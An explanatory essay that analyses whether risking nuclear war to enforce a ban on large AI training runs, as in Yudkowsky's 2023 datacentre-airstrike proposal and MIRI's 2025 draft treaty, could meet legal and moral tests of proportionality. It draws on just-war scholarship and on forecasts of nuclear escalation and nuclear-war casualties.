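# Proportionality in going to war when nuclear risk is weighed against the risk of extinction from AI

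## What did the 2023 proposal ask governments to accept?

Proportionality is one of the conditions that international law and moral philosophy place on going to war. It requires that the harm a state does by resorting to force not be excessive for what the force achieves. Even a government with the right to fight back against an attack can breach it by starting a war far more destructive than the wrong it wants to stop. Most discussions of proportionality concern familiar harms, such as the deaths in a border war. The condition is harder to apply to a proposal the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made in March 2023, because both sides of the comparison are risks. He proposed that governments accept some risk of nuclear war to lower the risk that artificial intelligence kills everyone.

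### The TIME article

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years. His article appeared in TIME shortly after an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips in a datacentre process data and automatically adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well. Developers don't write the system's behaviour by hand, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in circumstances unlike those of its training.

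Yudkowsky holds that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI with anything like present methods, it will kill every human being. In the article he argued that work on making such systems safe lags far behind work on making them capable. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to the systems of 2023, and he thought that safety, in the minimal sense of "not killing literally everyone", could very reasonably take at least half as long. He also argued that researchers could not rely on trial and error, as engineers usually do, because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. If those premises are right, a six-month pause would achieve almost nothing.

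Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down large clusters of chips, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and track every chip sold. If intelligence showed a country outside the agreement assembling a large cluster, he wrote, the others should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

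In the article, Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to state explicitly that "preventing AI extinction scenarios is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was the only way to make large training runs less likely.

The ranking is by far the easier of these to accept. A full nuclear exchange could kill billions of people, but extinction would kill everyone and prevent any later generations. Ranking extinction as worse doesn't settle how much nuclear risk governments should accept to make it less likely. Almost everyone would rather lose a hand than die, but almost no one would have a hand cut off to escape a one-in-a-million chance of death. Whether governments should run the risk depends on how probable the exchange is and how much safer the strike makes the world. Yudkowsky left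 both open, so "some risk" could mean one chance in ten thousand or one in two.

The benefit he named is also indirect. The allies would accept nuclear risk in exchange for fewer large training runs, which matters only because, on his view, one of those runs would sooner or later end in extinction. A government that doubts this link would be accepting a great risk for very little benefit.

### What he meant by a risk of nuclear exchange

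Yudkowsky clarified on Twitter that he was proposing a conventional strike on a datacentre that might kill everyone on Earth. He said the allies should be ready to carry it out even if the datacentre's owner has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in reply. The risk of a nuclear exchange was that the other side would launch. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* had reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", a reading he rejected. He added that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him, and that he saw no reason to abandon it to ban large clusters of chips.

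This answers the charge about nuclear threats but not the other complaint in the same piece. Vice argued that an airstrike by the United States or China on a datacentre in the other country would start a war, "full stop", with billions dead if it became a full nuclear exchange. Its evidence was thin. The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over American territory, and Vice inferred that neither country would tolerate bombs. The incident shows how sensitive both governments are to intrusion, but it is little evidence of how far either would escalate. Still, the complaint is about the consequences of a conventional strike, which can include a nuclear war that another state starts. Assessing proportionality therefore requires deciding how far deaths caused by the retaliating state count against the state that struck first.

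Yudkowsky's clarification went further than his article in one respect. Suppose, he wrote, that Britain, the United States and China believe that large clusters carry some risk of annihilating humanity, and that Russia sets out to build one. They would not think it in their interest to let Russia proceed, even if it were certain that Russia would answer a strike with nuclear weapons. The article had asked the allies to run "some risk" of a nuclear exchange, whereas this example makes retaliation certain and the danger from AI "some risk". The remark is about what governments with that belief would judge to be in their own interest, so it falls short of a moral endorsement, but it shows that his case never relied on escalation being unlikely. Much then depends on how large the risk from AI is, and on whether Russia would retaliate with one warhead or thousands.

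Yudkowsky wanted the allies to announce all this well in advance. If Russia expected a credible nuclear threat to make them back down, but they had resolved to strike regardless, the result would be a war that neither side had foreseen. He blamed unclear commitments of this kind for both world wars. He pointed out that this reasoning holds even if the clusters are harmless, because governments that misjudge one another's resolve are in danger either way. This is a good argument that governments that have already decided to strike should say so, but it doesn't support the decision itself. Critics also doubt that the announcement would stop a determined nuclear power from building the clusters.

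Yudkowsky also conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance declaring its intent to strike outsiders would be doing something extraordinary. As a precedent, he offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. That strike was likewise meant to destroy a dangerous capability before it existed, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. He did not expect any government to adopt the proposal. He said he had been blunt about the force the treaty would require so that honest critics could argue that the treaty did not justify it.

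### From the article to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky returned to the thesis in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The book is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Soares defends stating the danger this starkly. He says that, in his experience, elected officials respond better to a frank account of superintelligence than to talk of deepfakes, and he argues that fixing lesser problems would not stop the race to superintelligence.

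On the same page he reprints an endorsement of the book from Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. Shanahan doubts that the present course leads to extinction but wants prudent steps against the worst case. Many people hold some version of this view, which is easy to accept when the steps carry little risk, but an airstrike on a nuclear power carries a great deal. The less likely someone thinks extinction is, the harder such a strike is to justify, so people who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about how much nuclear risk to take on.

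In November 2025, four researchers on MIRI's governance team turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetical operations) and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Inspectors would monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

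States that refuse to join are the weak point of any such scheme. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Article I of their draft treaty therefore requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by the others to prevent the development of superintelligence in states outside the treaty. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, after which countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or an airstrike. Article XII provides for "Protective Actions", and Article XI provides for a dispute procedure that should keep unnecessary ones to a minimum.

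The draft is more guarded about nuclear war than the TIME article. Scher and colleagues observe in a footnote that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring them. They consider even one such failure with superintelligence too many, describing a single non-signatory's success as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange", and want governments to treat it accordingly. Yudkowsky had ranked extinction by AI above a nuclear exchange. If the two are only comparable, a strike is harder to justify, because it makes sense only if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least about as much as it raises the probability of a nuclear exchange. However, "comparable" may be meant loosely, since the draft's preamble refers to the deaths of all people.

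Yudkowsky argued from the conviction that everyone will die. Scher and colleagues share much of his pessimism, but they contend that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable and would justify a worldwide halt. They apply the phrase "proportionate to the risks" to their whole package of chip controls, inspections and limits on research, most of which kills nobody. Someone could accept that package and still reject an airstrike that might bring on a nuclear war.

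Governments would also have to accept that a coalition might bomb a site whose next training run would, in all likelihood, have harmed no one. Article II presumes that AI development exceeding the limits without authorisation is an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. When the draft appeared, developers had already released models that exceeded the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and neither is a superintelligence. The drafters set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and because better algorithms will make a run of any given size more capable in later years. That is a sensible way to set a regulatory limit, but the same limit would also serve as a trigger for force.

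### The datacentre case

In the hypothetical datacentre case, a coalition of states, some of them nuclear-armed, has banned large training runs. A nuclear-armed state outside the coalition is completing a datacentre that could carry one out. Diplomacy and sanctions have failed. The coalition is considering a conventional airstrike on the datacentre, and the state that owns it has threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

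The proposal's comparison depends on two probabilities. The escalation risk is the probability that the strike leads to a nuclear exchange. The risk reduction is the amount by which the strike lowers the probability of extinction by AI, and it can be far smaller than that probability itself. If the strike lowers the probability of extinction from 20 per cent to 19 per cent, the risk reduction is one percentage point. Most of the risk can remain because developers can rebuild or carry on in another country. The same difficulty applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a later proposal that rival states deter one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

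The case considers only one strike, which makes the proposal look somewhat better. A thirty-year moratorium may need enforcing more than once. If a coalition carried out ten strikes, each with an independent 5 per cent risk of escalating to a nuclear exchange, the chance of at least one exchange would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But one strike might deter later builders, so that the coalition would need few strikes.

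Lawyers and philosophers call the rules on when a state may resort to force *jus ad bellum*. The strike in the datacentre case would be preventive, meaning that it would target a feared future threat that is not yet imminent. The datacentre is unfinished, and any catastrophe would require further steps after its completion. Under these rules, the strike would have to be necessary, meaning that no less harmful measure would achieve the same end. The failure of sanctions goes some way towards showing this, though a cyberattack might achieve the same end with less danger of war.

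Proportionality is a separate requirement. Even where nothing gentler would work, a strike may do too much harm for what it achieves, and the coalition must then live with the threat. In the datacentre case, proportionality is a condition on starting a war, though the word also refers to a rule on single attacks within a war already under way. Lawyers disagree about whether to measure the force against the attack it answers or against the aim it serves.

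One way to compare the two risks is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 100 lives. The method can compare outcomes as different as the destruction of a city and human extinction, provided that someone can supply the probabilities and values. People dispute whether anyone can, and whether a government may act on the result.

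The datacentre case assumes, for the sake of argument, that the coalition has some right to use force, and many lawyers would reject that assumption. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and a state that trains an AI system on its own soil has not attacked anyone. The Security Council condemned the Osirak strike, which Yudkowsky himself uses as a precedent. A defender of the airstrike would have to argue that a threat to everyone's survival amounts to an attack or that it overrides the rule. Anyone who finds both arguments unconvincing can condemn the airstrike without asking whether it is proportionate.

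## What does the proportionality requirement weigh?

If the coalition has some right to use force, whether the airstrike is proportionate depends on what is weighed against what. Lawyers mostly compare the force with the aim it serves, and that comparison can leave out a resulting nuclear war entirely. Philosophers compare the harm with the good, and most would count a nuclear war as part of the harm, but they disagree about how much of it the side that struck first is responsible for.

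### The legal rule and its two readings

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence but sets no express limit on the amount of force. That limit comes from customary law, the rules that states come to accept as binding through their practice. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that self-defence covers only measures that are proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it. Kreß (2026) notes in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*, a study of the war in Gaza, that the court has kept to both conditions ever since, including in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

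The *Nicaragua* judgment also made an armed attack a precondition of self-defence. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012), in *Article 51*, a commentary on the Charter, conclude that a state facing a lesser use of force must not respond with force across a border. They defend this harsh result by citing the danger of escalation. They reject the reply that proportionality would stop a small war from growing, because they think the principle is too vague to give clear guidance. On their account, the law guards against escalation mainly by restricting who may use force. The datacentre case waives that restriction for the sake of argument, so it has to rely on proportionality to limit escalation, even though these lawyers think the principle is too vague for that.

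In *The inherent right to self-defence and proportionality in jus ad bellum*, Kretzmer (2013) distinguishes two meanings of "proportional to the armed attack", which he calls "tit for tat" and "means-end". A tit-for-tat test compares the defender's force with the attack it has suffered. A means-end test compares that force with what a legitimate defensive aim requires, which may be far more than the attacker used. Kretzmer generally prefers the means-end test because the legality of force depends on its aim, but he thinks tit for tat may suit the response to a limited attack.

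Tit for tat gives the coalition no usable limit on force. The datacentre's owner has attacked nobody, so there is no attack to match, and on a strict reading even one bomb is too many. A defender of the strike might instead measure it against the catastrophe the coalition fears. Since that catastrophe would kill everyone, no war could exceed it, and this measure would allow unlimited force regardless of how likely the catastrophe is.

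The means-end test does better, but its result depends on how the coalition describes its aim. If the aim is to disable one datacentre, one successful raid is enough and a second would be excessive. If it is to stop the owner from ever training such a system, the coalition could justify bombing power stations and chip factories, and attacking again whenever the owner rebuilds. A campaign to prevent superintelligence anywhere has no obvious end. A government could therefore loosen the limit on force by adopting a broader aim. Kretzmer observes that disputes about proportionality are usually disputes about legitimate ends. The question is whether the defender may only halt and repel the attack that has occurred, or may also protect itself against the same enemy's future attacks or deter them.

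According to Kreß, Kretzmer would let the victim of an attack reduce reasonably foreseeable threats unless the attack was limited, local and unconnected to earlier ones. Nolte finds that too permissive. Kreß suspects that the two would seldom reach different results, and that they mainly disagree about how soon the victim must expect the next attack. Both assume that the state has already been attacked, so even Kretzmer's more permissive standard gives the coalition little support. Kreß also holds that overthrowing the attacker's government could be a legitimate aim only in a case as exceptional as Nazi Germany. A war to replace a government that insists on building datacentres would presumably not meet that standard.

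### Does the damage itself count in law?

A pure means-end test does not take into account the size of the disaster that might follow. If one raid is the least force that will destroy the datacentre, the raid passes, no matter how likely a nuclear reply is. Kreß calls this "functional" proportionality, which in his view is a necessity test that applies throughout the operation, covering the choice of targets and the length of the fighting. "Quantitative" proportionality would also weigh the damage the defence does against the damage it averts. The functional test is the agreed minimum, but it is uncertain whether current law also contains the quantitative one.

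Roberto Ago, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission in 1980, made the most prominent case against requiring the defensive aim to outweigh the harm. He wrote that what matters is the result the defence has to achieve, and that the force needed may be out of proportion to the attack. In 2018 a committee of the International Law Association, a body of scholars and practitioners, took the opposite view and asked whether achieving the legitimate aim outweighs the harm. Recent state practice slightly favours the committee's view. Norway and Ireland, for instance, both cited civilian suffering when they criticised Israel's operation in Gaza as disproportionate. But governments hesitate to endorse a general rule, and Kreß suggests two reasons. The first is that states disagree about which kinds of damage count, and the damage is hard to predict. The second is that a quantitative rule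 could oblige a state to stop fighting before it had achieved its defensive aim, as the coalition would if it had to leave the datacentre standing.

Kreß leaves open whether a quantitative limit applies in general, but argues that one applies at least where an armed group attacks from territory whose authorities can't stop it. In such cases, the damage must not substantially outweigh the harm the victim has suffered and still expects. He finds that Israel's operation exceeded this limit by March 2025 at the latest. His argument doesn't directly extend to the datacentre's owner, who could stop the threat. Scholars who apply a quantitative test to all self-defence are just as cautious, and condemn only force whose harm greatly outweighs the harm of letting the attack continue. A coalition could pass that test while doing somewhat more harm than it prevented.

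In his figures for Gaza, Kreß estimates the expected harm without a war by supposing that Israel would still have taken sensible precautions, such as regrouping its forces at the border. By the same method, the coalition would have to compare the strike with a world in which it kept up its other defences, perhaps including covert sabotage and research on AI safety. The strike would add less if those defences worked well.

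Harm to third states has no settled place in the proportionality requirement. The functional test excludes it, as it does all other side effects, and the quantitative test, as Kreß applies it, compares one side's losses with the other's. His comments on bystanders offer only hints. International law recognises a plea of "state of necessity", which allows a state to avert a grave danger by breaking an obligation. If a mere bystander would suffer, the interest being protected must outweigh all other considerations. Kreß endorses this strict standard, but he also holds that the plea can never excuse the use of force.

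His other hint is a diplomatic note of 1836, written after a border incident with the United States. In it Mexico's envoy argued that a state may not defend itself to the evident injury of a third party unless the danger is imminent, no other means can avoid it, and the harm it fears is "infinitely greater" than the harm it will do. Both rules were made for cases where the defender enters another country's territory, which differ from the case of a country downwind of a nuclear war between other states. If the rules also apply to that case, the coalition owes more care to neutral populations than to the owner's population. It would also fail the first condition of the Mexican standard, because the danger from an unfinished datacentre is not imminent.

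The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense* (2013–14), doubts that the law forbids going to war when the expected harm is excessive, since he finds no such rule in treaty or custom. He also sees a case for not having one. No international police force stops aggressors, so the prospect of resistance has to deter them, and a legal limit might make victims hesitate to fight back. But he has no doubt that a war can be morally wrong because it does too much harm, even if the law permits it.

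### Which goods and harms count morally?

When Soviet troops marched into Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for fighting them. Yet hardly anyone thinks it should have done so, because the fighting might have grown into a nuclear war across the world. The philosopher Thomas Hurka uses this case in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) to show that risk alone can make a war disproportionate, even when its cause is just. The chance of success matters too, since a war with only a small chance of achieving its aims does too much expected harm for its expected good. An airstrike that barely delays the owner is therefore hard to justify, even if its aim is human survival.

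Hurka rejects the simplest moral test, which would add up every good and every harm that a war causes. In his view, the only goods that count are those contained in the war's just causes. The Second World War ended the Depression, for example, but economic growth could not make an otherwise disproportionate war acceptable. Just causes are of two kinds. A sufficient cause, such as resisting aggression, can justify war by itself. A contributing cause, such as disarming an enemy or deterring future aggressors, adds weight only once a sufficient cause exists. Hurka notes that if disarmament is only a contributing cause, the Osirak raid was wrong, because Iraq's possible future use of a weapon could not justify an attack by itself.

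On this account, survival counts towards proportionality only because the datacentre case assumes a right to use force. If preventing extinction is a sufficient cause, the lives of everyone now alive count in full, and so does deterring other builders. Without a sufficient cause, the owner's future capability is treated like Iraq's reactor.

A distant good can still count in a war's favor. Hurka says that a war that really ended all war would get massive credit for doing so, even though that good would depend on other governments' later decisions not to fight. A fall in the danger from AI thirty years from now counts in the same way. But the good must come from achieving the just cause, not from the steps taken to achieve it. Hurka gives the 1991 Gulf War no credit for the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians, because the accords became possible through the building of a Western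 and Arab coalition, not through the liberation of Kuwait. Likewise, if planning the airstrike together improved relations between the United States and China, that would not help to justify the strike.

The benefits of a war must also be measured against an alternative. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the proportionality criterion*, argues that this alternative must include a moral qualifier. McMahan shows why a purely factual prediction is inadequate: if a state would otherwise commit genocide, almost any war looks beneficial by comparison. His solution is to exclude any good or harm the state itself would have done by acting otherwise. Under this rule, a coalition that says its own companies will race ahead if the moratorium collapses cannot count avoiding its own dangerous system as a benefit of bombing someone else. It can count only the danger from the owner and other outsiders.

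Hurka doesn't restrict harms in the same way as benefits. Economic gains can't help to justify a war, but economic losses count against it, so there is some case for counting the growth and new medicines the world would lose by halting AI. These losses matter less than they first seem to, because most of them come from the moratorium, which the coalition adopted before it considered any strike. The bombing adds only the loss of what this datacentre would have produced.

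McMahan's distinctions further reduce the weight of this loss. He suggests that a loss which leaves people well off may matter less than one that leaves them suffering, and he treats killing as worse than preventing a rescue. In his view, a strike that saves twenty civilians but kills ten others as a side effect is disproportionate. But he thinks the strike would be proportionate if it instead killed ten enemy soldiers who also serve as medics, and ten patients died because each medic had been due to perform life-saving surgery the next day. People who would have been saved by a drug the datacentre would have helped discover are in the same position as those patients, so their deaths count, but for less than the deaths of people killed by the bombs.

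### People who are liable to harm and people who are not

Someone who threatens others without justification can lose part of their protection against harm, and McMahan calls such a person "liable" to a certain amount of it. Narrow proportionality limits what a defender may do to people who are liable. Wide proportionality limits harm to everyone else. (Kretzmer also uses the term "narrow proportionality", but for a comparison between the harm that force does and the benefit to the state using it.)

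Liability doesn't require malice. A driver distracted by her phone is liable to lethal force if nothing else will save the pedestrian in front of her, though she hardly deserves to die. The owner's leaders, and perhaps the engineers finishing the datacentre, might be liable in this way even if they believe their system is safe. On McMahan's account, however, an aggressor is liable to be harmed for the sake of a benefit only if he is responsible for its absence. The engineers are responsible for the danger their own project creates, but it is much less clear that the coalition may kill them to deter developers in a third country, although Hurka would count that deterrence in the strike's favour.

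A raid on an unfinished building might kill few people, and if so, narrow proportionality will rarely decide the case. Wide proportionality will decide it, because nearly all the victims of a nuclear exchange would have done nothing to forfeit their protection. McMahan requires a lesser-evil justification for harming such people, meaning that the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm done. In his example, whose precision is admittedly artificial, killing five people as a side effect of saving a hundred is proportionate but killing six is not. The cautious legal wording, by contrast, allows the harm to exceed the good by some margin.

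The weight given to lives lost makes a large difference. Suppose that a strike carries a 5 per cent risk of escalating to a nuclear exchange that would kill 100 million people, for an expected toll of 5 million. If lives lost and lives saved have equal weight, the strike must save more than 5 million lives in expectation. With about eight billion people alive, it must therefore reduce the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.06 percentage points. At McMahan's ratio of twenty lives saved for each life lost, the threshold is 1.25 percentage points. The figures are illustrative, and McMahan doesn't present his ratio as a rule.

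Neutral populations belong on this side of the scale. Hurka expressly sets them aside, but wide proportionality covers harm to people who are not liable, and a family in Brazil is no more liable than a child in the owner's capital. Neutral populations do differ from the bystanders in McMahan's example, where some people die so that others may live. Extinction would kill the family in Brazil too, so the strike exposes them to one danger while protecting them from another. McMahan accepts that a benefit can offset an economic harm when both go to the same people. If that extends to risks of death, a ratio of twenty to one is too strict for people whom the strike makes safer on balance, leaving aside whether they must first agree to it. The ratio would still apply to people whose overall danger rises, such as those living beside a military base that the owner would target.

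### Who answers for the retaliation?

These figures assume that the coalition must count the people the owner's missiles would kill. If those deaths count only against the owner, the coalition must weigh little more than the deaths of the people inside the datacentre, and almost any worthwhile risk reduction will outweigh them.

The argument for holding the owner responsible begins with ordinary self-defence. Hurka thinks a man does nothing wrong by fighting off an attacker, even if he knows the attacker will then take out his frustration on someone weaker. Many would say the attacker is responsible for that later assault. Similarly, a country need not surrender to an invader even if its successful resistance would set off an arms race, and eventually a war, among its neighbours.

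Another argument is that counting threatened retaliation in full would reward extreme threats. Any nuclear power could make the coalition's use of force against it disproportionate by threatening something monstrous enough, and the most ruthless governments would get the most protection. Hurka quotes the theologian Paul Ramsey making a similar point about guerrillas who hid among Vietnamese peasants. Ramsey wrote that holding the guerrillas' enemy responsible for the peasants' deaths would be like granting a state immunity for having "the shrewdness to locate his missile bases" in its cities.

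Taken to its conclusion, however, the argument abolishes proportionality. Whenever one side has a just cause, the other side's resistance is wrong, so the resisters would be responsible for every death that follows from it. NATO would have done nothing objectionable by fighting for Czechoslovakia in 1968, even knowing that nuclear war would result. Hurka finds that very hard to accept. His own examples also don't support discounting all such deaths. He imagines fanatics who will respond to a just war with suicide attacks on the defender's civilians. The bombers' deaths seem not to count against the war, but the defender may still have to weigh the deaths of its own civilians. People in the coalition's cities would be in the same position as those civilians.

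Hurka also considers several views between a full discount and none. One gives reduced weight to all harm that depends on another's wrongful choice. Another discounts only harm to the person who makes the choice, such as a volunteer who stands in front of a military target. A third also discounts harm when the enemy's choice merely affects how much damage an attack does, as when Iraq was slow to repair water plants bombed in 1991. The last two views would count all the harm from a nuclear launch against the coalition, because the residents of a targeted city haven't chosen the launch and it starts a new process of destruction, as Hurka says a Soviet response would have done in 1968. The harm would count for less only under the first view or under a complete discount, which Hurka rejects. He finds no decisive argument for any of the intermediate views and leaves the matter unresolved.

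McMahan asks whether an invented state, Justitia, may keep fighting a war against Aggressia, whose own cause is unjust. Aggressia threatens that if Justitia fights on, it will destroy the capital of Justitia's closest ally with a nuclear weapon. The argument for counting the ally's dead in full is that they have forfeited nothing, and that their deaths are just as great a loss when another government is to blame. Aggressia can be fully guilty of mass murder while Justitia also acts wrongly, because it knew what would follow. On this reasoning, the owner in the datacentre case is guilty of launching the missiles, but the coalition must still count every death it foresees when it decides whether to strike.

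The remaining worry, about incentives, is serious. A state can protect itself by making a monstrous threat, and NATO's restraint in 1968 suggests that nuclear powers already do. But the coalition can take this into account without ignoring anyone's death. Hurka allows that discouraging further aggression counts as a benefit of resisting it, and a coalition could likewise count some benefit from showing that nuclear threats don't guarantee immunity. It would then have to weigh that benefit against the expected deaths.

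Even someone who favours discounting has less reason to apply it here than in McMahan's example, because the discount applies to wrongful choices and it is far from clear that everything the owner did in reply would be wrongful. Under ordinary international law, bombardment is a form of armed attack, so the owner would have a right of self-defence. A nuclear strike on cities would be wrong on almost any view. But a nuclear exchange could also grow out of a false alarm, or out of a conventional reply that each side in turn felt bound to answer, and then there might be no single wrongful choice to blame. Hurka adds that the objection from wider violence is much more persuasive against outside interveners than against a country under attack. The coalition can reply that it is among the prospective victims, though nobody has attacked it yet.

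A moderate discount remains defensible. In a later essay, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), Hurka gives more weight to the harm an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. Deaths that result from the owner's decision are not direct in that sense, so they might lose the extra weight given to killing but still count one for one against the lives saved. With the illustrative figures above, the strike would then have to cut the probability of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points, compared with 1.25 under the full twenty-to-one standard.

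## How likely are nuclear escalation and extinction by AI?

The thresholds of 0.06 and 1.25 percentage points rest on two invented figures, a 5 per cent risk of escalation and a death toll of 100 million from a nuclear exchange. Because nuclear weapons exist and superintelligence doesn't, we know more about how a nuclear exchange would kill people than about how superintelligence would. But the figure the coalition most needs is the chance that a strike on a nuclear-armed state leads to an exchange, and that is one of the hardest to estimate.

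### The background risk of nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of nuclear specialists. It covered 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of forecasting world events. The researchers asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist answered 5 per cent, the median superforecaster 1 per cent, and a sample of the American public 10 per cent. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. But few of the specialists came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where most of the wars they were judging would begin.

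If the risk is the same every year, 5 per cent over twenty years is about 0.25 per cent a year, and 1 per cent is about 0.05 per cent a year. Older surveys produced higher figures, partly because they covered smaller events. In a 2005 survey, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack of any size within ten years, or roughly 2 per cent a year. No attack occurred in that period, but this is only weak evidence against a 20 per cent forecast.

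The historical record doesn't show which of these figures is right. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk were a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of eighty years without nuclear use would be about 45 per cent. At 0.05 per cent a year, it would be about 96 per cent. Only yearly risks above roughly 4 per cent fit the record badly, so estimates of even the background risk of nuclear war rest mainly on judgement.

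The background risk also exists whether or not anyone bombs a datacentre, so the coalition has to estimate how much bombing one would add to it.

### The risk that a strike escalates

Some of the answers that Williams and colleagues collected come closer to this. Their median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Tripling the two medians gives about 15 per cent for the specialists and 3 per cent for the superforecasters. Both figures include every other route to nuclear war, so the conflict itself would add about ten percentage points to the specialists' estimate and two to the superforecasters'. This is a rough calculation, because multiplying the medians of separate answers need not give the median of their products. A "violent conflict" could also be anything from a border clash to a long war, whereas the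 coalition plans one raid.

Several attacks on nuclear-armed states have not led to nuclear use. India bombed sites in Pakistan in 2019 and 2025, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at bases deep inside Russia. This is mildly reassuring, but so few cases are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if each strike had a one-in-four chance of provoking a nuclear reply, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that ten in a row provoked none. Governments also tend to attack when they expect restraint, whereas the datacentre's owner has promised not to show it.

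The most direct study of escalation is the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). In three workshops, thirty-six forecasters, nuclear experts and country specialists worked through imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with twenty-five deaths, perhaps as many as a night raid on an unfinished building would cause. Participants then estimated the chance of escalation from each step to the next: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on an American state.

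For one of the Chinese crises, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied such a war after eleven seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. The range is so wide partly because each final probability is the product of the probabilities of five steps. Someone who puts each step at 10 per cent gets one in 100,000, and someone who puts each at 1 per cent gets one in ten billion, although both would call every step unlikely. The smallest estimates probably all just mean "never", so the twenty orders of magnitude overstate the real disagreement. But one in 100,000 and one in ten billion are still different beliefs, and expertise in nuclear weapons made no difference to how high or low a participant's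 estimates were.

The workshops offer somewhat better evidence about what a nuclear exchange would look like. Participants generally agreed that the most likely first use was a test or demonstration, which the study counted as nuclear use if it took place outside the state's own territory. In about two-thirds of cases, their figures also implied that a war was more likely to stop at regional nuclear use than to escalate further. If they are right, the owner is much more likely to detonate a nuclear weapon than to destroy cities, and the coalition should not assume that any nuclear escalation would kill as many people as a full exchange.

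Those who discussed China thought that threats to the regime were especially dangerous. A government that expects superintelligence to secure its rule, or its survival against the coalition's own AI, might treat the raid as such a threat, even though the loss of one building is not one in itself. We can't tell from the study how much this matters, because the estimates varied so much that no comparison between types of crisis came close to statistical significance.

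Leaders with far more information have done no better. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy thought the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war were between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Others in the same discussions disagreed strongly. In a history of the crisis quoted in the Carnegie Endowment study, James Blight and David Welch describe "hawks", who backed whatever was most likely to remove the missiles even at a small risk of disaster, and "doves", who wanted above all to minimise the risk of nuclear war. The peaceful outcome doesn't show who was right, because even on Kennedy's odds peace was at least as likely as war. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over the airstrike that the hawks favoured, so his odds are for a milder action than the one the coalition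 is considering.

Governments act on such figures anyway. In the autumn of 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson. Ukraine never encircled them, so the estimate was never tested. Similarly, before a coalition's airstrike, one adviser could put the risk of escalation at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, and the evidence would not show either to be wrong.

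### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

A nuclear exchange could range from one warhead on a naval base to thousands on cities. In the largest wars, most deaths might come from hunger rather than the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. In their worst case, even if everyone shared food equally, wasted nothing and ate the feed meant for livestock, food production in the second year would provide about 1,080 kilocalories per person per day, slightly less than an average body uses at rest.

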